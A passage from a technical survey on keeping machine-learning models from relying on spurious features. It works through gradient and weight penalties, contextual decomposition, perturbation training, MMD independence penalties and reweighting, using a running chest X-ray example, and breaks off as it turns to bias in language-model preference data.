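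Their test on Decoy MNIST is closer to the X-ray problem. The researchers added a grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. With ordinary training, accuracy was 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary MNIST.

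*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) later repeated this test, comparing the penalty with ordinary training, and found similar results.

| Test accuracy on Decoy MNIST | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Trained without the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 55% | About 96% | 96% |
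| Rieger and colleagues | 60.1% | 99.0% | Not given |
| *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* | 78.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The penalty therefore removed this artefact almost completely in three separate implementations. But this artefact is easy to remove, because the squares are always in the corners and never overlap the digit, so the masks are perfect and cover nothing useful.

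Ross and colleagues also tested their penalty on tabular data. They joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Without the penalty, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test data. When they penalised the model's gradients on the four iris columns, removing those measurements barely changed its accuracy.

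### Penalising weights

In a linear model, a team can penalise a feature's weight directly. Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, divide the features into causal ones ($C$), spurious ones ($S$) and the rest ($R$), and give each group its own penalty:

$$\sum_{n} \ell(\theta; x_n, y_n) + \sum_{G \in \{C,\,S,\,R\}} \lambda_G \; \underset{j \in G}{\text{mean}}\; w_j^2$$

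Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $w_j$ is the weight on feature $j$, and $\lambda_G$ sets the strength of the penalty for group $G$. Each penalty is an average over its group, so a long list of words doesn't count for more than a short one. Unlike the gradient penalty, these penalties do not depend on the model's confidence.

Two students sorted words from film and book reviews into the groups by judging whether replacing a word would probably change a review's sentiment. The researchers then tested each model on ordinary reviews and on versions that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment.

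| Treatment of the words | Films, original | Films, rewritten | Books, original | Books, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty on every word | 84.5% | 56.7% | 85.3% | 41.2% |
| Spurious words deleted | 83.5% | 63.3% | 85.0% | 51.0% |
| Penalty on spurious words only | 83.6% | 63.2% | 85.7% | 54.5% |
| Penalty on every word not named as causal | 84.3% | 70.0% | 85.5% | 64.1% |

For film reviews, penalising the spurious words was no better than deleting them. The larger gains came from naming the causal words, those that should matter, and penalising all the others. These gains depended on how many causal words the students named. With 65 instead of 362, accuracy on the rewritten film reviews was 65.8%.

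The same method can also be used for fairness, to discourage a model from using a feature such as gender. Wang and colleagues flagged gender in law school admissions records. Without the penalty, the share of admitted applicants whom the model correctly predicted would get in differed by 10.2 percentage points between men and women. The penalty reduced this gap to 2.3 points and barely changed accuracy (from 79.6% to 79.5%).

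### Penalising the contribution of a group of pixels

A neural network has no single weight for a tag, and slopes at single pixels can miss a factor that consists of many pixels together. Rieger and colleagues therefore penalise the combined contribution of a whole group. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), works on the scores that a network calculates for each class before turning them into probabilities. It proceeds as follows:

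1. Choose a group of pixels $S$, such as those that show the tag.
2. At each layer of the network, split the result into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. At the last layer, $\beta + \gamma$ equals the original scores.
3. Convert the group's part to a scale between 0 and 1, and compare it with a target that the expert has set. For an irrelevant group, the target is an importance of zero.
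4. Add the difference to the training loss, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$.

$$\sum_i \sum_c -y_{i,c}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c + \lambda \sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - \mathrm{target}_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

CDEP reached about 97% in both of the later Decoy MNIST tests, slightly less than the gradient penalty. It outperformed the gradient penalty on a version of MNIST in which every digit had its own colour during training and the colours were inverted in the test images. No mask can separate a digit's colour from its shape, because both are in the same pixels. But a single pixel reveals colour without revealing shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of individual pixels. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. An accuracy of 31% is still poor, and a team could solve this problem by converting the images to grey. The experiment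 mainly shows that an expert can express knowledge about combinations of pixels.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. To reduce a slope, the training program needs the slope of that slope, which takes more time and more than doubles the memory required, according to Rieger and colleagues. CDEP avoids this by calculating its scores during the network's normal forward pass. However, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes a competing penalty, points out that CDEP needs custom rules for each type of layer. This can make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, which include today's large language models.

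### Penalising a direction inside the network

Some factors have no location at all. A blurred X-ray is blurred everywhere, so a mask would have to cover the whole image. One option is to apply the gradient penalty to the network's internal representation. If $h$ is the list of numbers that a layer produces, and moving $h$ in the direction $v$ corresponds to more blur, then the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\big(v^\top \nabla_h f\big)^2.$$

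This is the squared slope of the output along the blur direction. An expert then only has to supply examples with and without blur, and a simple classifier can estimate $v$ from them. People may also find it easier to correct a model in terms of concepts than pixels. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) attribute this argument to a 2021 paper by Stammer and others.

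A network may represent one concept along many directions, so if a penalty covered only one of them, the network could still use the others. Joshi and colleagues needed about 300 rounds to erase word overlap from a language model one direction at a time.

### Masks from the making of synthetic images

A program that combines or edits images can record which pixels it changed, so it can produce masks without an annotator. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) uses this record of where each pixel came from, called provenance, to guide a gradient penalty.

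One of their sources is CutMix, a common technique that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Let $M$ be 1 where a pixel comes from image A and 0 where it comes from image B, and let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the network's scores for the two images' classes. The penalty is

$$\big\lVert (1-M)\odot\nabla f_A + M\odot\nabla f_B \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. If A shows a sparrow and B a gull, the sparrow score should not respond to the gull's pixels, or the gull score to the sparrow's.

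The method can also use an image generator that changes the background of a photograph while keeping the main object. The program compares the original and edited images, treats the pixels that changed most as background, and penalises the gradient of the correct class's score at those pixels. The written instruction to the generator supplies the expert knowledge by specifying what may change.

On Waterbirds, where the background usually reveals the type of bird, accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with edited images, and 80.7% with both edited images and the penalty. On two datasets that were not built around a spurious background, adding the penalty to the edited images improved accuracy by less than one point.

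Nagano and colleagues also tested whether the masks mattered or whether any gradient penalty would have helped. The network had to locate a bird in a photograph after training on images labelled only with species names.

| Training | Localisation accuracy |
|---|---|
| CutMix alone | 62.3% |
| With a penalty on random pixels | 60.5% |
| With a penalty on all pixels | 61.1% |
| With a penalty guided by provenance | 65.1% |

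Penalising the wrong pixels gave worse results than using no penalty, so the gain came from the masks. The extra computing was modest here. Memory use rose from 10 to 14 gigabytes and each pass through the data took 7% longer, but training needed fewer passes.

### Zero slope at the training images

A slope describes only what happens very close to one input. Heo and colleagues object that a function can be flat at every training image and still change a great deal between them. The X-ray example shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the tag and $s$ the lung sign, both +1 or −1 as before, and replace the linear predictor with

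$$z = 2.20 \times \frac{3t - t^3}{2} + 1.39\,s.$$

When $t$ is +1 or −1, the fraction is also +1 or −1, so this model makes the same predictions as the old one on all thousand images. But its slope with respect to the tag is $3.30\,(1-t^2)$, which is zero at both values. The gradient penalty on the tag is therefore zero, even though the model relies on the tag as heavily as before and would still be right only 10% of the time in a hospital where the link is reversed. A neural network can represent a function like this, but a linear model can't because its slope is constant.

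Strong smoothing would prevent this, because the function has to rise steeply between −1 and +1. Heo and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes the point for a Gaussian process, a model that starts with a probability distribution over smooth functions and updates it with data. The input has a core feature $x_1$ and a flagged feature $x_2$. For each feature, a length scale determines how far the input must move before the function can change much. The inverse squares of the length scales follow a Gamma distribution with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha/\beta$ means a very smooth function. The model also learns that the slope with respect to $x_2$ is zero at every training point. The theorem then gives a lower bound on how much the prediction changes when $x_2$ moves by $\delta$:

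$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\geq\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the change grows in proportion to $\alpha/\beta$, so keeping it small requires a very smooth function, even after all the slopes have been set to zero. In principle the function could be smooth in the flagged feature only, but neural networks have no separate smoothness setting for each feature, and general smoothing also makes the model less responsive to core features.

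The theorem is better read as a statement about proportions than as a strict guarantee. If every training outcome changes sign, the fitted function does too, so no positive lower bound can hold for both versions of the data. The proof also assumes, among other approximations, that $\delta$ is small compared with the distance to the training points. The researchers derive a similar relationship for two-layer neural networks, where the size of the change grows with the sum of the squared weights.

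A small experiment supports the argument. Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter, so the ideal boundary between the classes is a vertical line. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary was vertical near each training point but curved overall. Adding a strong penalty on the network's weights straightened it.

### Training on altered versions of the flagged factor

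Heo and colleagues propose perturbation training instead. The program changes the masked pixels and requires the prediction to stay correct:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \mu \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big\}$$

Here $m_n$ is the mask, so the perturbation $\epsilon$ affects only the flagged pixels. The constant $\kappa$ limits how much each pixel can change, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the perturbed images.

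This catches the curved model above. For a sick patient with both the tag and the lung sign, the model gives a 97% chance of disease, for a loss of 0.03. If the perturbation changes the tag from +1 to −1, the chance falls to 31% and the loss rises to 1.18. The model can avoid that loss only by relying less on the tag. But if $\kappa$ is below 2, the perturbation is too small to flip the tag, and the model may stay correct throughout the permitted range while still relying on the tag.

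Checking every possible perturbation is impossible for a real image, so the researchers compare three approximations.

| Form | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds random noise to the flagged pixels several times and averages the losses | May miss the most harmful change |
| Worst-case | Changes the flagged pixels step by step in the direction that raises the loss, staying within the limit | Takes more computing, and may not find the true worst case |
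| Certified | Calculates a range that must contain the output for every permitted change, then trains on the worst end of that range | Works poorly in large networks |

In the linear X-ray model, if the lung sign is present and the tag can be anything from −1 to +1, the log-odds must lie between −0.81 and 3.58. For a sick patient, the certified form uses the lower bound, −0.81, in training. In a deep network, the program calculates such a range at every layer and combines the extremes, even if they could never occur together. The ranges therefore widen with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend this form only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

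Their Theorem 2 explains why perturbation training needs less smoothing. It uses a quantity $C$, the greatest distance along the flagged feature from any possible input to the nearest one on which training has made the loss small. The change in the prediction is then at most

$$2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max},$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the largest change in the flagged feature and the largest value of the function. If training covers the whole range of the flagged feature, $C$ is zero and so is the bound, however wiggly the function could otherwise be. The theorem doesn't say how to achieve a small $C$, and that is harder when the flagged factor consists of many pixels.

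### When many features are flagged

Heo and colleagues' Proposition 1 illustrates the problem. A linear model has to predict a number $y$ from $D$ flagged features, each exactly equal to $y$, and one core feature, equal to $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. With the average form of perturbation training and noise of variance 1, the weights come out as

$$w_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{1}{D+K} \text{ (each)}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{K+D}.$$

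| $K = 10$ | Weight on each flagged feature | All flagged features together | Core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D = 10$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $D = 1{,}000$ | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A tag in a high-resolution X-ray can easily cover a thousand pixels. With that many flagged features, the model relies almost entirely on them, although each has a tiny weight. The noise differs from feature to feature, so averaging the features cancels most of it. The average of $D$ flagged features has a noise variance of $1/D$, compared with $1/K$ for the core feature, and the best predictor weights each source in inverse proportion to its noise variance.

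The proposition covers only the average form. In a linear model, the worst perturbation moves all thousand features in the same direction, so their effects don't cancel. In a neural network, the program has to search for the worst perturbation, and Heo and colleagues argue that this search becomes less reliable as the number of flagged pixels grows.

They therefore add the gradient penalty to the perturbation loss. Proposition 1 doesn't fully justify this, because adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to a feature in linear regression has the same effect on average as a penalty of $\sigma^2 w^2$. A gradient penalty with a strength of 1 would give the same weights as in the table. But a team can make the penalty as strong as it likes, whereas too much noise produces values no real image would have. With a strength of 1,000, the core feature's weight in the second row would rise from 0.01 to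 0.91.

The better argument for combining the methods comes from measurements on trained networks. The researchers made their own decoy dataset, in which one half of each image contained the real digit and the other half contained a decoy that revealed which digit it was. They measured the typical size of the gradients in the decoy half, and also divided it by their size in the half with the real digit.

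| Method | Slopes in the decoy half | Ratio of decoy slopes to digit slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| Certified perturbation training | 6.7 | 0.05 |

The gradient penalty made the decoy slopes very small but also flattened the response to the digit. Perturbation training kept a strong response to the digit but left some dependence on the decoy. Combining the two methods lowered both measures and raised accuracy to 96.9%, from about 70% with either method alone.

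### Whether forbidding wrong reasons teaches right ones

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object to the whole approach. They argue that penalising a model for wrong reasons does not make it learn the right ones, and that if a spurious feature is known, removing it from the data would be simpler and more effective. They also think the two parts of the loss can conflict, because an update that improves the label predictions may worsen the explanations.

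Their own method asks experts to mark what is relevant, such as the beak that distinguishes a blue grosbeak from an indigo bunting. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the whole network to predict the labels.
2. Give the network a copy of the image that shows only the marked region. Then adjust one added layer so that the features extracted from the full image resemble those from the copy.

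They tested this on very small datasets. In one, the network had to distinguish drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. To check whether it had learned the intended rule, they showed it triangles and circles without bodies. After training on 50 drawings, accuracy was 58.7% with ordinary training, 61.6% with the gradient penalty and 77.2% with their method. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. Across their experiments, their method usually beat ordinary training, but the gradient penalty rarely did. Their method also had the highest accuracy when they added coloured or grey squares that revealed the label.

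Other results support the claim that naming right reasons helps more than naming wrong ones. Wang, Shu and Culotta got their largest gains when the students named more causal words. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with the toy colours, penalising every pixel except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, instead of almost 10,000. Penalising only the corners made the network less accurate than one trained in the ordinary way until it had enough data to learn the other rule.

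But this last experiment also shows that the two approaches are less different than Tao and Shokri suggest. A mask can cover everything outside the relevant region, and ruling out the wrong reasons then also specifies the right ones. The objection is strongest when the mask covers only one artefact. If an expert masks only a hospital's tag, the penalty does not stop the model from using the scanner's contrast instead.

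### Why not simply delete the artefact?

When an artefact is easy to isolate, deleting it works well. In the Decoy MNIST results of *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, a network trained without the grey squares reached 98.8%, the same as one trained with the squares and the gradient penalty, and it took less computing.

Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty because an expert's mask may be imprecise. Suppose a radiologist's mask for a tag also covers the edge of a shadow in the lung. Deleting the masked pixels would remove some of the evidence of disease. With a soft penalty, the model can still use those pixels if they improve its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

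Unlike them, Nagano and colleagues tested this with deliberately flawed masks. They took the masks that their program had produced and enlarged or shrank the region of the main object by up to 30%. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on both Waterbirds and a dataset of 200 bird species. This shows that the penalty tolerates errors at the edges of an object, though the experiment did not compare it with deletion.

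The softness doesn't protect against a systematic mistake. In the X-ray example, a $\lambda_1$ of 10 cut the tag's weight by 98%, even though the tag was the best predictor in the data. If an expert wrongly flagged the lung sign in every image, the same setting would remove nearly all of the sign's influence too.

Deletion also causes problems with real images. If a technician blacks out every tag, a black rectangle appears in the images of 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones, and it predicts disease as well as the tag did. To avoid this, the technician would have to fill the gap convincingly or black out the same corner in every image. The hospital would also have to treat new images in the same way, because a model trained without tags may give unpredictable results on images that have them. By contrast, the penalty and perturbation training need masks only during training.

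Deleting a column from a table avoids these problems but may not remove the information. Rieger and colleagues studied a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, their model would have recommended jail for 47% of those who were black and 22% of those who were white. Hiding race from the model changed these figures only to 44% and 23%, because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. The researchers then used CDEP to increase, rather than reduce, the importance of race and its interactions with other features. The figures fell to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

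## Penalising statistical dependence on the factor

Masks and edits work when someone can locate the flagged factor in each input, but some factors affect the whole input. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe a program that reads doctors' notes and predicts a diagnosis. The notes come from several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and in how their doctors write. The database records the hospital for every note, but the hospital also affects the note's formatting, stock phrases and style, so nobody can simply mask it.

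It is hard even to say what the note would look like if a doctor elsewhere had written it. Feder and colleagues ask whether someone converting American text to British English should change "congress" to "parliament" as well as "colors" to "colours". Language models now make some edits practical. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses one to change the names and pronouns in a biography when gender is the flagged factor. Where no such edit is available, a team can instead use the recorded labels for the factor to penalise statistical dependence between it and the model's predictions. The team needs these labels only during training.

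### Which independence to require

A model is counterfactually invariant if changing the factor would not change its prediction. This implies a form of statistical independence that a team can test on ordinary data. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives the form for each way the data can arise. Here $f(X)$ is the prediction, $Z$ the factor, $Y$ the outcome, and $\perp$ means "is independent of".

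| How the data arose | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ | Among cases with the same outcome, predictions are unrelated to the factor |
| The input causes the label, with possible confounding but no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ | Predictions are unrelated to the factor overall |
| The input causes the label, with possible selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ | Among cases with the same outcome, predictions are unrelated to the factor |

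An invariant model can use only the part of the input that the factor does not affect, which in the X-ray example is the lung. Within each class, the lung sign is independent of the tag, so predictions based on the sign are too. But these predictions are not independent of the tag overall, because both the sign and the tag are more common among the sick.

Product reviews work differently because the text causes the helpful votes. A review's topic does not depend on its sentiment, so predictions based on the topic are independent of sentiment overall. This independence can fail if the reviews are selected. For example, if a collector keeps mostly helpful positive reviews and unhelpful negative ones, topics that readers find helpful become more common among the positive reviews.

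### Maximum mean discrepancy

To penalise dependence, the training program has to measure it. Veitch and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two distributions differ. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives the standard definition:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \big|\, \mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g] \,\big|$$

The MMD is the largest difference between the two groups' averages of any function in a class $\mathcal{G}$. Comparing only the average prediction would miss a difference between groups whose predictions have the same average but different spreads. If $\mathcal{G}$ is rich enough, the MMD is zero only if the two groups' distributions are identical.

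The program does not have to search through the functions. It uses a kernel $k$, a similarity score that is 1 for two identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $a$ and $a'$ are random draws from one group and $b$ and $b'$ from the other, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

This is zero when predictions from different groups resemble each other as much as predictions from the same group do. For a factor and an outcome with two values each, the two penalties are

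$$\text{marginal} = \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big).$$

The team chooses a measure of statistical dependence on the factor, multiplies it by a constant $\lambda$ and adds the result to the training loss. The program re-estimates the measure on each batch of examples.

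### The wrong penalty on the thousand X-rays

The disease causes the lung sign, so the conditional penalty is the right one for the X-rays. The table shows how the marginal penalty would fail. Each gap is the share of tagged patients whom a predictor classifies as sick minus the same share of untagged patients, in percentage points.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Gap, all patients | Gap, sick patients | Gap, healthy patients |
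|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Tag only | 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lung sign only | 80% | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Tag and sign, chosen to close the overall gap | 57% | 0 | −52 | −13 |

The predictor that uses only the lung sign classifies 74% of tagged patients and 26% of untagged patients as sick. The marginal penalty is positive because of this gap of 48 percentage points, even though the gap exists only because tagged patients are sick more often. It would also be positive for a perfect predictor. The conditional penalty is zero for both predictors.

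If the marginal penalty were strong enough to close the overall gap, a model with only these two features could be right at most 57% of the time. It can reach that figure by predicting disease for every untagged patient with the lung sign, 35% of tagged patients with the sign, and no one else. This model still relies on the tag, but now as evidence against disease, so the wrong penalty can reduce accuracy without making the model invariant to the tag.

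### What the theory promises when the data change

Veitch and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 concerns the invariant model with the lowest loss on the training data. Under certain conditions, no other invariant model would have a lower loss in the new setting, even though training used no data from there. The conditions are:

1. The causal graph is the same in both settings, and only the confounding or selection that links the factor to the outcome has changed.
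2. The outcome is equally common in both.
3. If the input causes the label, the association is purely spurious. There must also be either no confounding, or no selection and an outcome to which the confounder and the unaffected part of the input contribute separately, as terms in a sum.

Hospitals can easily violate the second condition. In the thousand X-rays, where half the patients are sick, a patient with the lung sign has an 80% chance of disease. In a hospital where 10% are sick, a patient with the same sign has only a 31% chance. A model whose predictions don't depend on the tag at all would still overestimate the risk there.

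The theorem also compares invariant models only with each other. A model that is not invariant may do better everywhere if the factor affects a useful part of the input, such as the length of a product review. Theorem 4.4 shows that the best invariant model also performs best in the worst case if the association is purely spurious and every value of the factor occurs with more than one outcome.

### Independence without invariance

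Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Independence concerns the distribution of predictions across a group, so it can hold even when changing the tag would change the prediction for an individual patient. Suppose the disease has a second sign, as informative as the first and independent of it within each class. A model could follow the first sign in tagged images and the second in untagged ones. It would diagnose the disease in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, with or without a tag, so its conditional penalty would be zero. But the signs disagree in 32% of patients, and adding or removing the tag would reverse the diagnosis for all of them.

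*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that, for a model that gives yes-or-no answers, no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on how often its predictions would stay the same if the factor changed. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee invariance, and a team that can make even a few counterfactual pairs should test the model on them.

Whether this matters depends on the goal. The model with two signs is right 80% of the time in any hospital, regardless of how the tag relates to the disease. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) shows more generally that when the outcome causes the input, and predictions are independent of the factor given the outcome, the model's average loss does not change if the link between factor and outcome changes. The conditional penalty therefore directly targets stable performance, but it is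 less suited to an expert who objects to the tag affecting any individual diagnosis.

### Experiments on text

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, first using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, labelled by whether the rating was high. They added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and selected reviews so that the suffix matched the label only 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes then gave exact counterfactual pairs. The star rating shapes the text, so the theory favours the conditional penalty. With that penalty, swapping the suffix changed 1.4% of predicted labels, and accuracy on ordinary reviews barely fell. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to stabilise predictions severely reduced accuracy.

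For a more natural factor, they used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment and set up two tasks. In one, the model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful, a label caused by the text. In the other, it predicted whether the product was in the "Clothing" category, a label that influences the text. They again fixed the match between factor and label at 30% in training and varied it in the test data. They also swapped positive and negative adjectives to see whether predictions changed.

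The penalty that matched the causal graph made predictions less sensitive to the swaps in both tasks. On the category task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive, as we might expect from the X-ray arithmetic. Models trained without a penalty did badly when the link reversed, and on the helpfulness task their accuracy fell below chance when the match rose to 80%. Models with the right penalty did better under the reversal but lost some accuracy on data like the training set.

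These results support the theory, but the researchers created the link between factor and label themselves, by selecting reviews or by setting different thresholds for helpfulness. The causal assumptions therefore held more closely than they would in most real data. Swapping adjectives also changes only part of a review's sentiment.

MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, has a naturally occurring correlation between negation words and contradictions. Its annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy but slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label.

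Joshi and colleagues found that "not" is often necessary for a contradiction, so erasing the word is risky. The conditional penalty suits such words better than erasure does, because a model that used "not" correctly and was always right would incur no penalty.

### Combining the penalty with reweighting

The conditional penalty splits each batch by outcome as well as by factor, which leaves few examples to compare. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) point out that if 10% of patients are sick, a batch of 16 contains about two sick patients. An estimate of the MMD between tagged and untagged sick patients is then nearly useless. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024, which may be why the conditional penalty worked well for them.

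Makar and colleagues avoid the split by first reweighting the data so that the factor and the outcome are unrelated. In the weighted X-rays, the lung sign appears in half of the tagged and half of the untagged images, so the marginal penalty no longer counts against a model that uses it. They minimise

$$\sum_i u_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}_u^2(\phi_0, \phi_1), \qquad u_i = \frac{p(y_i)\,p(z_i)}{p(y_i, z_i)},$$

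where $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the network's internal representations of the untagged and tagged images, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the subscript on the MMD means that it uses the weights too.

With unlimited data, reweighting alone would be enough in their setting. With limited data, its results are noisy, and the penalty reduces the noise by ruling out models that distinguish the two groups. For a linear model, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average tagged and the average untagged image in the balanced data. If the MMD is at most $\tau$, the component of the model's weight vector along $\Delta$ has length at most $\tau / \lVert\Delta\rVert$. A conspicuous factor makes $\Delta$ large, so even a weak penalty constrains the model. Makar and colleagues also prove that, if the representation contains enough information to determine the outcome, the loss in any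 hospital with the same rate of disease exceeds the loss on balanced data by less than $2\tau$.

They tested the method on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the outcome and the patient's sex as the factor. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the AUC on test data with the same link between sex and pneumonia, and on test data without it.

| Method | Same link | No link |
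|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The ordinary model is a poor baseline because it had not learned the shortcut properly. It scored 0.71 on data with the same link, where ranking patients by sex alone would score about 0.86. Reweighting is a fairer comparison. Adding the penalty to it raised the score on data without the link from 0.69 to 0.75, a gain several times the standard errors, though from only five runs.

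On their own version of Waterbirds, the combination also did best when the link between bird and background changed. It even helped when the training data had no such link, because the penalty helps the model learn to ignore the background from fewer examples. This advantage disappeared with unfiltered background photographs, many of which were hard to identify as land or water. The conditional penalty was especially sensitive to these photographs.

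Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, reached a similar conclusion with a related design. Their network splits its internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the factor, and a penalty discourages dependence between the parts. They tested several measures of dependence on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans, and also trained networks against a second classifier that predicts the factor. The best models combined a penalty with rebalanced data. We can infer little about the penalties above from their MMD results, however, because their formula compares the distributions of the two parts with each other. Two identical parts would score about zero, even though each could be predicted perfectly from the other.

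Like reweighting alone, all these methods need examples of each outcome with and without the factor. A factor with many values is also harder to handle. Makar and colleagues suggest either using a different measure of dependence or comparing every pair of values, which would mean 45 MMD terms for ten hospitals.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

When the factor is a protected attribute such as sex, fairness researchers call independence overall "demographic parity" and independence given the outcome "equalised odds". A bank's model satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of men and women. It satisfies equalised odds if it approves the same share of men and women among those who would repay, and also among those who would not. If repayment rates differ between the groups, a model that predicts repayment at all generally can't satisfy both.

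Theorem 3.2 implies that counterfactual fairness leads to one criterion or the other, depending on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether that is a sound ethical basis for choosing between them. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a case in which counterfactual fairness matches a third criterion, calibration, where a given score means the same chance of the outcome in every group.

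Fawkes and Evans' work suggests a limit to this approach. They prove that when all variables are discrete, an invariant model can almost never use variables that the factor affects, and the exceptions require effects that cancel exactly. Many researchers argue that race or sex influences nearly everything recorded about a person. If so, the only strictly counterfactually fair model may be one that gives everyone the same prediction.

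### When the factor labels are wrong

Teams often have imperfect records of the factor, and some factors have no obvious label. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, all but one of which need factor labels, and has to divide images into two groups by properties such as object size. There is little research on errors in factor labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) warns that many corrections degrade severely when labels are wrong, but it addresses outcome labels. Makar and colleagues flipped only 1% of the labels in their bird experiment.

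Suppose that, in the X-ray example, the hospital's records are wrong about the tag for a random 10% of images. Reweighting by these records leaves the tag on 74% of the images of sick patients and 26% of those of healthy patients, so its log-odds fall only from 2.20 to 1.07, and nearly half of its influence remains.

The conditional penalty tolerates such errors better. A model that uses only the lung sign still incurs no penalty. For a model that uses only the tag, the gap within each class shrinks from 100 points to 49. The penalty is therefore weaker, but it still discourages use of the tag, and a larger $\lambda$ can compensate. This requires the errors to be random within each class. If staff looked for the tag more carefully on images with a visible shadow, the recorded tag would be correlated with the lung sign even among sick patients, and the penalty would discourage the model from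 using the sign.

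## Removing unwanted cues from preference training of language models

In the X-ray example, the label is a diagnosis. When developers train a language model to give better answers, the label is usually a person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. People tend to choose responses that are longer, use more lists and bold type, agree with the user (sycophancy), or appear to have completed the task. These features are like the hospital's tag because they help predict the choice but don't make a response better.

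In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used 700,000 comparisons for training, and the longer response was chosen in about 60% of them. They point out that if the figure were 80%, a model could be right 80% of the time just by counting words.

### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

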